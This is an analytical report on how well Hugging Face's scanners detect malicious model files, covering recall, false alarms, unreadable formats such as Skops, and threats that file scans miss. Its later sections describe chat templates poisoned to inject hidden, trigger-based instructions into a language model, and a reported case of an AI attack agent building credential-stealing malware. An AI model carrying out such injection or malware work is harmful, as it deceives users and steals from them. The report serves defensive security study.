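Ali and Case identify the attacker's technique as one that researchers had already described in a published study. Qin and colleagues used the same study as the source of the seven files that no scanner could read. A miss rate that leaves out unreadable files can therefore exclude attacks that people actually use.

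Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August 2026 and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164. They describe two of these as real malware. One was disguised as a small language model and had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of its upload. The other collected login details and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield detected it three hours after upload, and Hugging Face disabled access to it after the researchers reported it.

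In these cases, Hugging Face acted within a day or two after somebody reported a model, but even a quick response can help only people who have not yet loaded the model.

### Known samples and new attacks

Ali and Case provide the most direct comparison between known and newly uploaded malicious models, because they ran the same four file scanners on both. The known samples are the 84 files from the published set, and the new uploads are the 41 malicious models that ModelShield detected on Hugging Face in the spring of 2026.

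| Scanner | Known samples flagged | New uploads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 of 84 (94%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 (89%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 of 84 (98%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |
| Fickling | 2 of 84 (2%) | 33 of 41 (80%) |

PickleScan and ModelScan, which depend heavily on denylists, did much worse on the new uploads. Some of these were in formats that the scanners could not read, but PickleScan also missed 10 of the 19 files in plain pickle, the format it was made for. Ali and Case found that both scanners' denylists lacked functions that the new models used.

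ModelAudit's recall hardly changed. It missed three files, and it froze on all three without giving a verdict. However, it flags a great many harmless models. Fickling appeared to improve, probably because it has trouble with PyTorch archives, which made up a smaller share of the new uploads.

The 56% for PickleScan is only a rough estimate of its recall on new malicious models. With just 41 models, sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 70%. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. If many of the others were tests of what scanners overlook, PickleScan might catch a larger share of the models that ordinary criminals make. The 41 also include only models that ModelShield detected, so PickleScan's recall on malicious models that ModelShield missed is unknown.

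The 56% recall is for the open-source version of PickleScan, which Ali and Case ran on their own machines, not for the hub as a whole. Hugging Face also uses four other scanners, so the hub should catch more than its import scan alone, but it is unclear how much more. The Qwen2 impostor got past all of the hub's scanners.

A fixed set of samples also cannot capture how attackers adapt. PickleScan and ModelScan are free, so an attacker can test a file privately and keep changing it until neither flags it. Guardian and JFrog's scanner are harder to test in private, but the hub shows their results to everyone, including the uploader. Pradhan and colleagues showed that some malicious files built to evade detection could pass every scanner on Hugging Face. Ali and Case tried 29 published attack variants, many of them designed to evade detection. PickleScan flagged 14 and ModelScan flagged 9.

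High recall on known samples is still useful because attackers copy one another. The nine remote-control models that Casey and colleagues found all contained the same code, with different addresses for the attacker's computer. Zhao and colleagues print almost identical code from one of ten malicious models that a single account uploaded, and note that it resembles an earlier case that JFrog found. A scanner that recognizes this code will stop anyone who reuses it without changes.

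An attacker who has tested a file against the hub's scanners before promoting it may face almost no risk of detection until somebody reports the file or the developers update their rules. A new attack may therefore be much more likely to get through than a recall of 94% or 99% on these samples suggests.

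## How often the scanners flag harmless models

Most of the pickle files that Hugging Face marks "unsafe" are harmless. Published estimates of the share range from 96% to 100%, although they count different things, and the lowest comes from a company that sells a scanner. The share is so high mainly because scanners flag functions that ordinary models use, and because malicious files are so rare that even a good scanner will usually flag more harmless files than malicious ones.

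These estimates are the share of flagged files that are harmless, or 100% minus the scanner's precision. They are not false positive rates, which are the share of harmless files that a scanner flags.

### Why ordinary models get flagged

Python's `getattr` function takes an object and a name and returns whatever the object stores under that name. JFrog's example of a routine use, `getattr(Detect, 'forward')`, comes from YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images. `Detect` is the part of the network that locates objects, and `forward` is the function that runs it. An attacker could instead use `getattr` to look up a function that runs operating-system commands.

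An import scan reports `getattr` in both cases. The cases differ in the arguments (the values that the file passes to the function), which the scan does not examine. Taking `getattr` off the denylist would stop the false alarms but let attackers use it freely. Ali and Case point out that adding more functions to the list doesn't help either, because many functions can be harmless or malicious depending on their arguments and effects.

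Scanners also flag harmless models for using other common functions. Qin and colleagues describe a weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that sets up standard network layers with `functools.partial`, which fixes some of a function's arguments in advance. BoltzGen, a protein-design model, refers to a routine function for adding up measurements. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling flagged both models.

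Hugging Face's own software also produces files that its scan flags. The transformers library saves training settings in `training_args.bin`, which uses `getattr` to look up fixed options, such as how the learning rate should change during training. In the forum thread *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*, a beginner who had followed a Hugging Face tutorial asked why the hub had flagged this file. In *Why would the model have a file marked as unsafe*, umarbutler asked a similar question about a model made with Hugging Face's training tool.

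Mend, which checks Hugging Face's "unsafe" warnings for its customers, leaves `training_args.bin` out of its reviews. Its documentation, *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, explains that the file is only for fine-tuning and that software does not open it when loading a model in the standard way. Many people who see a warning about this file will therefore never load it.

### False positive rates in tests

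Tests of the same scanners have produced very different false positive rates. The table compares results from Qin and colleagues, who used a benchmark with 959 harmless files, with those from Ohayon and colleagues, who counted 255 harmless files in the older test set they used.

| Scanner | Harmless files flagged, benchmark of 959 | Harmless files flagged, older set of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 7.5% |
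| ModelScan | 4.9% | 100% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 42.9% |

The 100% figure for ModelScan is probably a mistake. *PickleBall* (2025), which assembled the older set, found that ModelScan flagged none of the harmless files in that set. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as flagged if ModelScan reported any issue, and by that measure it flagged every file in two datasets, harmless or malicious. They may have misread ModelScan's output or run it with unusual settings.

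ModelScan's 4.9% is more believable, but it excludes the files that ModelScan could not read, about a fifth of the benchmark. Qin and colleagues attribute Fickling's 99.5% to a default allowlist that permits only a few of Python's built-in functions and types. By contrast, the company that develops Fickling reported that 99% of harmless files passed, so the two tests may have used different settings or versions.

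PickleScan's 28.7% includes its milder warnings about unknown functions. Qin and colleagues also collected the hub's own results for 8,859 pickle-based files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026:

| Hugging Face's result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

A third of these files had some kind of warning, but only 21 had the strongest one, "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr`.

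All 21 of the strongest warnings were therefore false, but 21 is a small sample. Even if 13% of such warnings were correct, a sample of this size would contain no malicious files about one time in 20. Every repository in the sample had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and malicious models may be more common among less popular ones.

### Where the 98% estimate comes from

Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face are harmless, but they do not explain how they calculated this. They add that Zhao and colleagues checked the flagged files by hand and found that none was trying to run an attacker's code.

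That overstates what Zhao and colleagues did. They searched models for functions that attackers can use, and published a partial list of the results. For pickle-based models, it contained these counts:

| Function | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| `getattr` | 3,775 |
| `exec` | 27 |
| `eval` | 23 |
| `os.system` or `posix.system` | 18 |
| `runpy._run_code` | 6 |
| `webbrowser.open` | 3 |
| `compile` | 1 |
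| **Total** | **3,853** |

Zhao and colleagues found no attacks among the uses of `getattr`, but they did not rule out attacks among the other 78 occurrences. They later identified 76 malicious models in pickle and related formats.

The 98% may come from this list, since `getattr` accounts for 98.0% of the occurrences. If so, it is a share of function occurrences, not of harmless files, and one file can contain several occurrences. Zhao and colleagues used their own list of risky functions rather than the hub's labels, and their data are from July 2024.

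The estimate may still be close to the truth. It fits the 21 harmless files that Qin and colleagues inspected, but a share of 90% would also fit them.

### JFrog's two claims about false positives

In a March 2025 blog post, JFrog reported that it had analyzed every model marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning, and that more than 96% were false positives. The post also claimed that JFrog's scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from scanners on the hub. JFrog (2025), a press release issued the same day, gave the second figure as "more than 96%".

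The first claim is about the hub's existing warnings, and the second is about JFrog's scanner. Suppose the hub had marked 1,000 models unsafe and 960 of them were harmless, as in the first claim. If the second claim also held, JFrog's scanner would clear about 922 of the 960 and leave 38 flagged. If it also kept the warning on all 40 malicious models, about half of the remaining warnings would be correct, up from 4%. But JFrog did not publish the counts behind either claim, and it may have described a single result in two ways.

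JFrog has a commercial interest in both claims because it sells model scanning, and a high rate of false alarms from other scanners gives customers a reason to buy JFrog's. JFrog itself also decided which warnings were false, so any malicious model it wrongly cleared would count as a false positive eliminated. An independent test would need someone else to check the models that JFrog cleared.

JFrog's scanner also raises false alarms, including the "Unsafe" results that Digregorio and colleagues got for harmless Keras models. But the first claim agrees with the findings of Qin and colleagues, who do not sell scanners. They do propose their own detector, though, so they too have some reason to emphasize the weaknesses of existing ones.

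JFrog complained that the hub had marked more than 28,000 models "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. It warned that users would learn to ignore the label, and blamed scanners that flag every Keras model with a Lambda layer. Lambda layers probably explain only a small part of the total, because Zhao and colleagues had found 72 of them on the hub the year before.

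Many of these warnings are correct if "suspicious" means only that a model can run code, but nearly all of them are wrong if it means the model is probably malicious.

### A warning that CIRCL disputed

CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, publishes models on Hugging Face, including one that rates the severity of software flaws. In a forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, it reported that some of its repositories had received an "unsafe" warning. CIRCL was "pretty sure" this was a false positive and asked how to report it.

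The only person who replied did not know the procedure either, but pointed to Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning and quoted its disclaimer, which gives an email address. The thread does not show which files caused the warning or whether Hugging Face removed it.

The warning was probably false. CIRCL handles security incidents professionally, and `training_args.bin` is a plausible cause, since people often fine-tune models of this kind with the transformers library. But a publisher's confidence does not prove that a file is safe, because an attacker could have replaced it without the publisher's knowledge. Somebody would still have to inspect the file.

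Publishers have good reason to dispute such warnings, because an "unsafe" label may make people suspect them of distributing malware. CIRCL's experience suggests that even a security organization can struggle to work out how to appeal.

### What Protect AI's totals count

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI, which sells the Guardian scanner, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Dividing the first of these figures by the number of versions scanned gives 8%, which is a ratio of issues to versions and not the share of models that are dangerous.

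A repository gets a new version when its owner changes the files, and Protect AI had scanned about three versions per repository. An issue is a single finding, and each flagged model had about seven on average. Suppose a repository contains two files that use `getattr`, and its owner edits the description four times, so that it has five versions. The two files could produce ten issues if Protect AI counts a finding again in each version, or two if it doesn't.

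The announcement does not define "models". If the term means repositories, which seems more likely, Protect AI had flagged 3.7% of those it scanned. If it means versions, the share was 1.2%.

The total combines "unsafe" and "suspicious" findings. Protect AI also flags code execution whatever its purpose, so the 51,700 models can include some that run harmless code. For these reasons, neither percentage is the share of models that are malicious.

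Other studies suggest that very few of the flagged models were attacks. Zhao and colleagues found 129 malicious models per million on Hugging Face, and Ali and Case found 390 per million. At those rates, 1.41 million repositories would contain between about 180 and 550 malicious models, or at most about 1% of the 51,700 models that Protect AI flagged. Both studies missed some malicious models, so the true number could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most of the flagged models to be attacks.

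Researchers sometimes treat these flags as established facts. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 models from Protect AI's public database in January 2026 and called them "known vulnerable models". They found that open-source projects on GitHub referred to 3,757 of these models. One, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories.

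The flag on this classifier was for code execution through pickle, which does not by itself show that the model contains an attack. If most of the other flags are similar, Nguyen and colleagues measured how widely developers use models that a scanner flags as risky, and their results are not evidence that malware has spread to thousands of projects.

The 16,977 models are only a third of the 51,700 that Protect AI had reported nine months earlier, although the hub had grown since then. Protect AI may have changed its rules, or the database may list only some of its findings, so the hub did not necessarily become safer.

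### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Suppose that a hub has 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. This base rate is slightly below the one that Zhao and colleagues found for models. A scanner with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% checks every file:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
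| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The scanner catches nearly all of the malicious files, but 9,999 of its 10,094 flags are false alarms, so its precision is only 0.94%. At the higher base rate that Ali and Case found, 390 per million, precision would still be about 3.6%.

A flag still raises the chance that a file is malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in 106. This is a good reason to use another model if one is easily available, but very weak evidence that the uploader attempted an attack. If the hub's reviewers spent ten minutes on each flagged file, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours.

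At the same recall, half of the flags would be correct only if the scanner flagged about one harmless file in 10,500. None of the three open-source scanners comes close to that rate in the benchmark by Qin and colleagues. The benchmark is too small to confirm such a low rate, because a scanner could flag none of its 959 harmless files and still flag one in 1,000 harmless files on the hub.

Among the files that the scanner does not flag, about five per million are malicious, down from an already low 100 per million before the scan. The reduction depends on recall. If recall were 56%, as it was for PickleScan on the new malicious models that Ali and Case found, about 44 malicious files per million would remain.

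Many studies summarize a scanner's performance with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision depends on the share of files that are malicious, so the F1 score does too. The scanner in this example would have an F1 score of about 93% on a test set of 100 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, but about 2% on the hub. A high F1 score in a published test therefore does not mean that most of the scanner's warnings on a hub will be correct.

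Accuracy, the share of all files that a scanner classifies correctly, is even more misleading. The scanner in the example is right about 989,996 of the 1,000,000 files, or 99.0%. A scanner that never flags anything would miss every malicious file but still be right about all 999,900 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 99.99%.

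## What the labels say about files no scanner can read

A scanner's recall and precision describe its verdicts on files it can read. Most of Hugging Face's scanners support only some formats, and the final label does not always show when a file's format is unsupported. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious files in a format that none of the hub's scanners supported, and the hub labeled both "Safe".

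### "Nothing found" and "not examined"

If a scanner reads a file and finds no threat, that is evidence that the file is harmless, and the strength of the evidence depends on the scanner's recall. But a scanner may also raise no alarm because it could not read the file, in which case the file is as likely to be malicious as it was before the scan.

A label that doesn't separate files the scanner found clean from files it couldn't read can hide most of the remaining danger. Suppose a hub has 100 malicious files and its scanner catches 95% of those it can read. If it can read every file, it misses five malicious ones. If it can't read a tenth of the hub's files, and malicious files are equally common in every format, it misses all 10 malicious files in that tenth and four or five of the other 90. More than two-thirds of the malicious files it misses are then files it never examined. Attackers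 can also choose their format, and if half of the malicious files were in formats the scanner couldn't read, that share would be about 95%.

In their test of three open-source scanners, Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, sorted scans that produced no security finding and no other remark into four categories:

- *Clean*: the scanner finished its analysis and found nothing relevant.
- *Not applicable*: the scanner does not claim to cover the format.
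- *Incomplete*: the scanner did not reach a definite judgment.
- *Error*: the scanner failed, or the researchers' software could not interpret its output.

ModelScan's recall depends heavily on whether the files it failed to finish analyzing are counted. It was 100% on the malicious examples that ModelScan finished, but 31% on all 70 malicious examples in the test. Fickling returned "not applicable" for 25 of the 145 examples, 10 of them malicious. ModelScan never returned "not applicable" but failed to finish more than half of the examples, so a scanner may accept a file for scanning and still be unable to analyze it.

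### The upload test

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether a hub's scanners protect users when the safeguards in the loading software fail. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded a malicious file for each of the six code-execution flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. Each file opened a command shell, and the researchers did not disguise it.

They ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanners' developers had some time to respond. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting skops package* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, gives 7 August 2025 as the disclosure date for one of the Skops flaws. The test therefore probably took place in late August 2025 or later.

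For comparison, the researchers also uploaded ordinary Keras models in two formats, the current `.keras` and the older HDF5. Some had a Lambda layer and others had none. In the harmless models the Lambda layer did nothing, and in the malicious ones it opened a shell. The malicious HDF5 model was identical to the file for one of the Keras flaws, so there were 11 files in total:

| File | Malicious? | Import scan | ClamAV | Guardian | JFrog | Final label |
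|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras flaw 1 (`.keras`) | Yes | not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras flaw 2 (`.keras`) | Yes | not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Queued | None |
| Keras flaw 3 (HDF5) | Yes | not a pickle | No issue | Empty result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops flaw 1 (`.skops`) | Yes | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | not a model | Safe |
| Skops flaw 2 (`.skops`) | Yes | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | not a model | Safe |
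| Skops flaw 3 (pickle) | Yes | not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Lambda layer that opens a shell (`.keras`) | Yes | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Lambda layer that does nothing (`.keras`) | No | not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Lambda layer that does nothing (HDF5) | No | not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
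| No Lambda layer (`.keras`) | No | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| No Lambda layer (HDF5) | No | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Of the seven malicious files, four got the label "Unsafe", two got "Safe" and one got no final label. Of the four harmless files, two got "Unsafe" and two got "Safe". So four of the six "Unsafe" labels and two of the four "Safe" labels were correct.

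The import scan and ClamAV each gave the same result for every file, so neither distinguished the malicious files from the harmless ones. Digregorio and colleagues had expected this from ClamAV, which isn't designed to find flaws in machine-learning libraries. The import scan reported that none of the 11 files were pickles, but one was. The scan flagged the same contents in some of the researchers' later uploads, so it could have detected this attack if it had recognized the file as a pickle.

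The final labels therefore depended on Guardian and JFrog's scanner. Each gave a warning for three of the seven malicious files, but the only file both warned about was the pickle file for Skops flaw 3.

Guardian returned "No issue" for five files, for three reasons. Two were harmless Keras models, so the result was correct. One was a Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer, which Guardian missed even though it has a rule for Lambda layers and had rated a harmless Lambda layer "Suspicious". The other two were Skops files, a format Guardian had no rules for.

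JFrog's scanner returned "No issue" for the Keras flaw 1 file. The Keras flaw 2 file stayed in the queue without a verdict, so we can't tell whether the scanner would have caught it. JFrog did know about part of flaw 2, because one of its researchers had reported that part at about the same time as Digregorio and colleagues.

### Why two malicious Skops files got a "Safe" label

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer way to share scikit-learn models, and built in support for publishing them on its hub. In August 2026, the Skops documentation page was still titled "Secure persistence with skops". The company was promoting the format as secure, although no scanner on its own hub could check Skops files.

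The four scanners gave three different results for the Skops files, none of which indicated that the format was unsupported. The import scan returned "Not a pickle", which was true but irrelevant to whether the files were safe. JFrog's scanner returned "Not a model", which was wrong, since a Skops file does contain a model. ClamAV and Guardian both returned "No issue".

Guardian's result probably follows from the way it works. The model scanner from Palo Alto Networks, which bought Protect AI, identifies a file's format and then looks up the threats for that type of model, according to the company's *Understanding Model Security Rules*. If Guardian does the same, it has nothing to look for in a format with no listed threats, and the scan can finish without a finding, just as it would for a harmless file.

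Digregorio and colleagues warn that the existing results "can create a false sense of security" and recommend a neutral result that tells users when a scanner does not support a file. However, a neutral result from Guardian might not have changed the final label. ClamAV had also returned "No issue", and the hub may label a file "Safe" after one such result if no other scanner reports a problem. ClamAV runs on every file, so almost any unsupported file could get the label this way.

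The label could have misled people with older software the most, and they are the ones who most need a scanner to catch what their software would let through. The developers of Skops fixed both flaws in version 0.12.0, so the two files threatened only users of earlier versions, but there can be many such users. Digregorio and colleagues found that after a Keras release with important security fixes, old versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. They did not look at downloads of Skops.

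Converting a model from pickle to Skops can also make its "Safe" label less informative. Three of the hub's scanners are designed to read pickle files, but none of them could read the Skops files in the test. The Skops file may still be the safer choice, since the Skops loader checks the types of objects in it and an ordinary pickle loader does not. The Skops developers provide a command for the conversion but warn users to run it only on files "which you absolutely trust", because it has to load them.

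JFrog's list of supported model types also leaves out safetensors, but this matters little because a safetensors file contains no code. A Skops file describes Python objects that the loader has to rebuild, so there is something for a scanner to find. "Not examined" is therefore a much more serious gap for Skops than for safetensors.

### What the final-label rule gained and lost

Because the final label is the most severe result from any scanner, one scanner can make up for another's miss. Guardian did this for the file for Keras flaw 1. JFrog's scanner did it for two other malicious Keras models, one that Guardian had passed and one for which Guardian had returned an empty result. The hub would have labeled two malicious files "Unsafe" using Guardian alone and three using JFrog's scanner alone. Using both, it labeled four.

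Protect AI had added four detection modules to Guardian by April 2025, and the announcement used Keras flaw 1 as an example of what the new rules could detect. Guardian's success with this flaw is therefore not evidence that it can catch attacks nobody has described yet.

The rule also carried scanners' false positives over into the labels. Both harmless models with a Lambda layer got the strongest warning because JFrog's scanner flagged them. A user who looked only at the label could not have told a layer that does nothing from one that opens a shell.

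If the hub had flagged files only when at least two scanners did, its results on these 11 files would have been much worse. It would have flagged only one of the seven malicious files, the pickle file, and still flagged both harmless models with a Lambda layer. Guardian and JFrog's scanner both wrongly flagged those two models, but they mostly detected different malicious files.

Gaps in scanner coverage were a bigger problem for the final label than the way the hub combined results. The hub labeled every malicious file "Unsafe" if its format was supported and its scans finished, even when one of the scanners missed it. The three malicious files that did not get this label were the two Skops files and the one stuck in JFrog's queue. If JFrog had finished scanning that file, Guardian's result would have made its label at least "Suspicious".

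A hub could add a condition to the rule and label a file "Safe" only if a scanner that can read its format has finished scanning it. Other files without a warning could get a label such as "Not examined". In this test, the condition would have removed both wrong "Safe" labels and kept both correct ones. It would not prevent every mistake, because a scanner can miss an attack even in a format it can read.

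Another scanner can sometimes supply a missing verdict. In the test by Lan and colleagues, ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious examples that ModelScan had failed to finish scanning. But ModelAudit also wrongly flagged all 20 harmless examples that ModelScan had failed to finish. A hub that filled gaps with a scanner like ModelAudit would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. For Skops files, a hub had no other scanner to use.

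### How far the test results apply

The result of four out of seven, or 57%, is not an estimate of the hub's recall, because the researchers chose the files to test particular flaws they had discovered. Even if the seven files had been a random sample of malicious models, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The two "Safe" errors shared a cause, as did the two false positives, so the 11 files provide fewer than 11 independent observations.

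The test also covered only two frameworks, and neither is common among recent uploads. Of the models that Ali and Case scanned in the spring of 2026, 93.0% were for PyTorch, 0.8% were for TensorFlow or Keras, and 2.9% were for classical machine learning, which includes scikit-learn. Most of the malicious models that researchers have found on the hub use pickle-based formats, which its scanners are better equipped to check.

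The flaws were already public and the researchers had not disguised the files, which made the test easier for the scanners than an attack by someone trying to avoid detection. But scanners are probably less well equipped to recognize files that exploit recently discovered flaws than ordinary malicious pickles. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The small sample matters less for the finding about unsupported formats, because one malicious file with a "Safe" label is enough to show that the hub could give this label to a file that no suitable scanner had examined. Both Skops files also got identical results, which suggests a consistent gap rather than a temporary fault. The test cannot show how many files on the hub were labeled "Safe" without a suitable scan.

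Unreadable file formats also contributed to the misses that Ali and Case found among new uploads in 2026, but those results came from individual scanners, not the hub's final labels.

### What has changed since 2025

It is unclear whether any of the hub's scanners can read Skops files now. JFrog's list of supported model types did not include Skops in October 2026. But the list also omitted `.keras` files, and JFrog's scanner on the hub had returned verdicts on several of those in the upload test, so the list may be incomplete or describe a different version of the product.

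The evidence about Guardian is just as indirect. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats*, updated on 28 October 2025, covers Prisma AIRS, a paid product. It lists "SKLearn Models" but doesn't mention Skops. That entry could cover every way of saving a scikit-learn model, or only the traditional ones based on pickle. The formats Guardian supports on the hub may also differ from those Prisma AIRS supports.

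Scanning Skops files seems feasible. HiddenLayer, another company that sells a scanner, lists Skops in its documentation, *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels*, among the formats vulnerable to one of the threats it covers. The hub did not use HiddenLayer's scanner in the test, and the listing does not show how well that scanner performs. Research tools also have gaps. Ali and Case's detector, ModelShield, supports 36 formats, but Skops is not in their table of them.

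Since the test, Hugging Face has also started looking files up in VirusTotal's database. The researchers have published their test files or the scripts that generate them, so the database may now contain exact copies of some, but an attacker's own version would not match.

The wording of the hub's labels may have changed slightly. Qin and colleagues' results for repositories created up to June 2026 include the label "Caution", which does not appear in the table from the upload test. Files without a warning were still labeled "Safe". These results cover only pickle-based files, so they do not show how the hub labels formats its scanners cannot read.

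Hugging Face's documentation did not explain this either. In July 2026, its page on malware scanning gave reasons why a file might have no badge, but an unsupported format was not among them. Its page on JFrog's scanner did not explain what users would see for such a format. According to the malware scanning page, a repository "will appear back as safe" once its owner removes a suspicious file. By that standard, a repository is safe if it contains no flagged file, even if scanners could not read some of its files.

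Nobody appears to have repeated the upload test. Anyone with an account could partly check whether the scanners can now read Skops files by uploading a harmless one and looking at each scanner's result. If JFrog's scanner still returned "not a model", that would mean it still can't read the format. A "no issue" result from Guardian would be inconclusive, because Guardian returned it both for harmless models it could read and for Skops files it couldn't. Testing whether Guardian now detects attacks in Skops files would require another malicious upload, with Hugging Face's permission.

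## Harmful content that file scans are not designed to find

Hugging Face's scanners mainly look for code that runs when someone loads a model file. A repository can harm its user in other ways, which a scanner may miss even when it works exactly as intended. These threats lie in five places:

| Where the threat lies | Why an import scan or antivirus check may miss it |
|---|---|
| Python code and configuration files | The import scan reads only pickle files, and a newly written script does not match known malware. |
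| Chat template | A poisoned template adds text to a conversation, which is also what ordinary templates do. |
| Unused space in a model file | The import scan does not read GGUF files, and the antivirus check skips very large files. |
| Behavior trained into the weights | The weights are numbers, with no function names or known malware among them. |
| Identity of the publisher | A file's contents do not prove who uploaded it. |

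In October and November 2026, researchers found attackers on Hugging Face using code files, chat templates and unused space.

### Code and configuration beside the weights

The import scan ignores Python scripts, and an attacker can easily write one that ClamAV does not recognize. A denylist would not help much either, because downloading something or starting another program is suspicious in a pickle file, but ordinary Python scripts often do both. A hub could warn users about every repository with custom code, but Siddiq and colleagues counted more than 36,000 of those, and most are probably harmless.

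In October 2026, the company Pluto Security reported a campaign that took advantage of this gap. According to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), the attackers used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories presented as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. They targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The attack worked without a software flaw if the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`, and the malicious program started before any model had loaded.

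The most popular of these repositories, `qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's server, and some versions also opened a reverse shell. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, but the attack seems to have reached real victims. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000, and Pluto saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later.

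JFrog found another case the following month and described it in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes. On 24 November, a new account published a fake Llama model that stole passwords, access keys and other credentials. The same attack code was in Python files and two pickle files, and the chat template also tried to run code.

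Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets, including an access key and a database password, to Hugging Face. From these secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

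Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, uploaded another fake model. This one had no weights for a pickle scan to examine. The harmful behavior was all in its Python code, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

Missing weights are a warning sign, since a language model cannot work without them. A person looking at the list of files might notice, and a simple automated check could too. Nearly a fifth of the repositories that Zhao and colleagues analyzed were empty, so flagging every repository without weights would cause many false alarms. Flagging only repositories with custom code and no weights would cause fewer, and would have caught both this model and `qwen2-tiny`.

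Only two of the 13 repositories mentioned in reports of the JFrog case were fake models. Nine were malformed repositories that the agent used to test how a program loads tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces for a model. The names of the other two suggest that they were meant to receive stolen data. A repository that receives stolen data may contain nothing that would harm someone who downloaded it, so a file scan may find nothing to flag.

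Leaving `trust_remote_code` off protects users only if the loading software respects the setting. The transformers flaw let a configuration file run code even when the setting was off.

Zafran Security found similar flaws in diffusers, another Hugging Face library, which has about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in another, so a repository could pass the check and still run its code. In one variant, the attacker would change the repository between the two steps and then restore it. A user who looked at the label before or after the download would have seen a verdict on a different version from the one they downloaded. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026.

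### Poisoned chat templates

An attacker can write a chat template that runs commands on the user's computer, as the first model in the JFrog case tried to do. Some software prevents this by running templates in a restricted environment. An attacker can also write a template that adds instructions to the conversation, which the model receives but the user never sees. The restricted environment does not stop this, because templates are meant to add text.

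Suppose someone asks a model to recommend accounting software. An ordinary template marks where the question begins and ends, and may add an instruction to be helpful. A poisoned template could also add an instruction to recommend the attacker's website, but only when the question is about accounting. The weights would be the same as in the original model, and the model would answer every other question normally.

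According to Promptfoo, poisoned templates pass the automated scans on hubs such as Hugging Face because they are valid template code, not binary malware. Legitimate templates also commonly contain conditions and added instructions, so a scanner cannot treat either as proof of an attack. It would have to judge what the added text is meant to make the model do.

Pillar Security, an AI security company, described this attack in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Its later *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports tests on 18 models and four programs for running them. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk*, models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, and the models usually included the attacker's links when the template contained instructions to do so. Researchers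 poisoned the templates in these experiments themselves, so the results show that the technique works but not how often anyone uses it.

TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face* reports that Pillar told Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about the problem in June 2025, before publishing it. Both replied that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability, and left users to check the models they download. So at least at that time, the hub's scanners were working as intended when they gave no warning about a poisoned template.

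Pillar argues that the obstacle to finding poisoned templates is practical rather than technical, because anyone can read a template and see what it adds. It counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which only about 2,600 had distinct chat templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read those templates in about 430 hours. A hub could reduce the work by comparing each template with the one from the model's original developer and reviewing only the differences. Reading the template on the hub's website is not always enough, because Pillar found that an attacker can make the site display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one.

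### The Malspark scan

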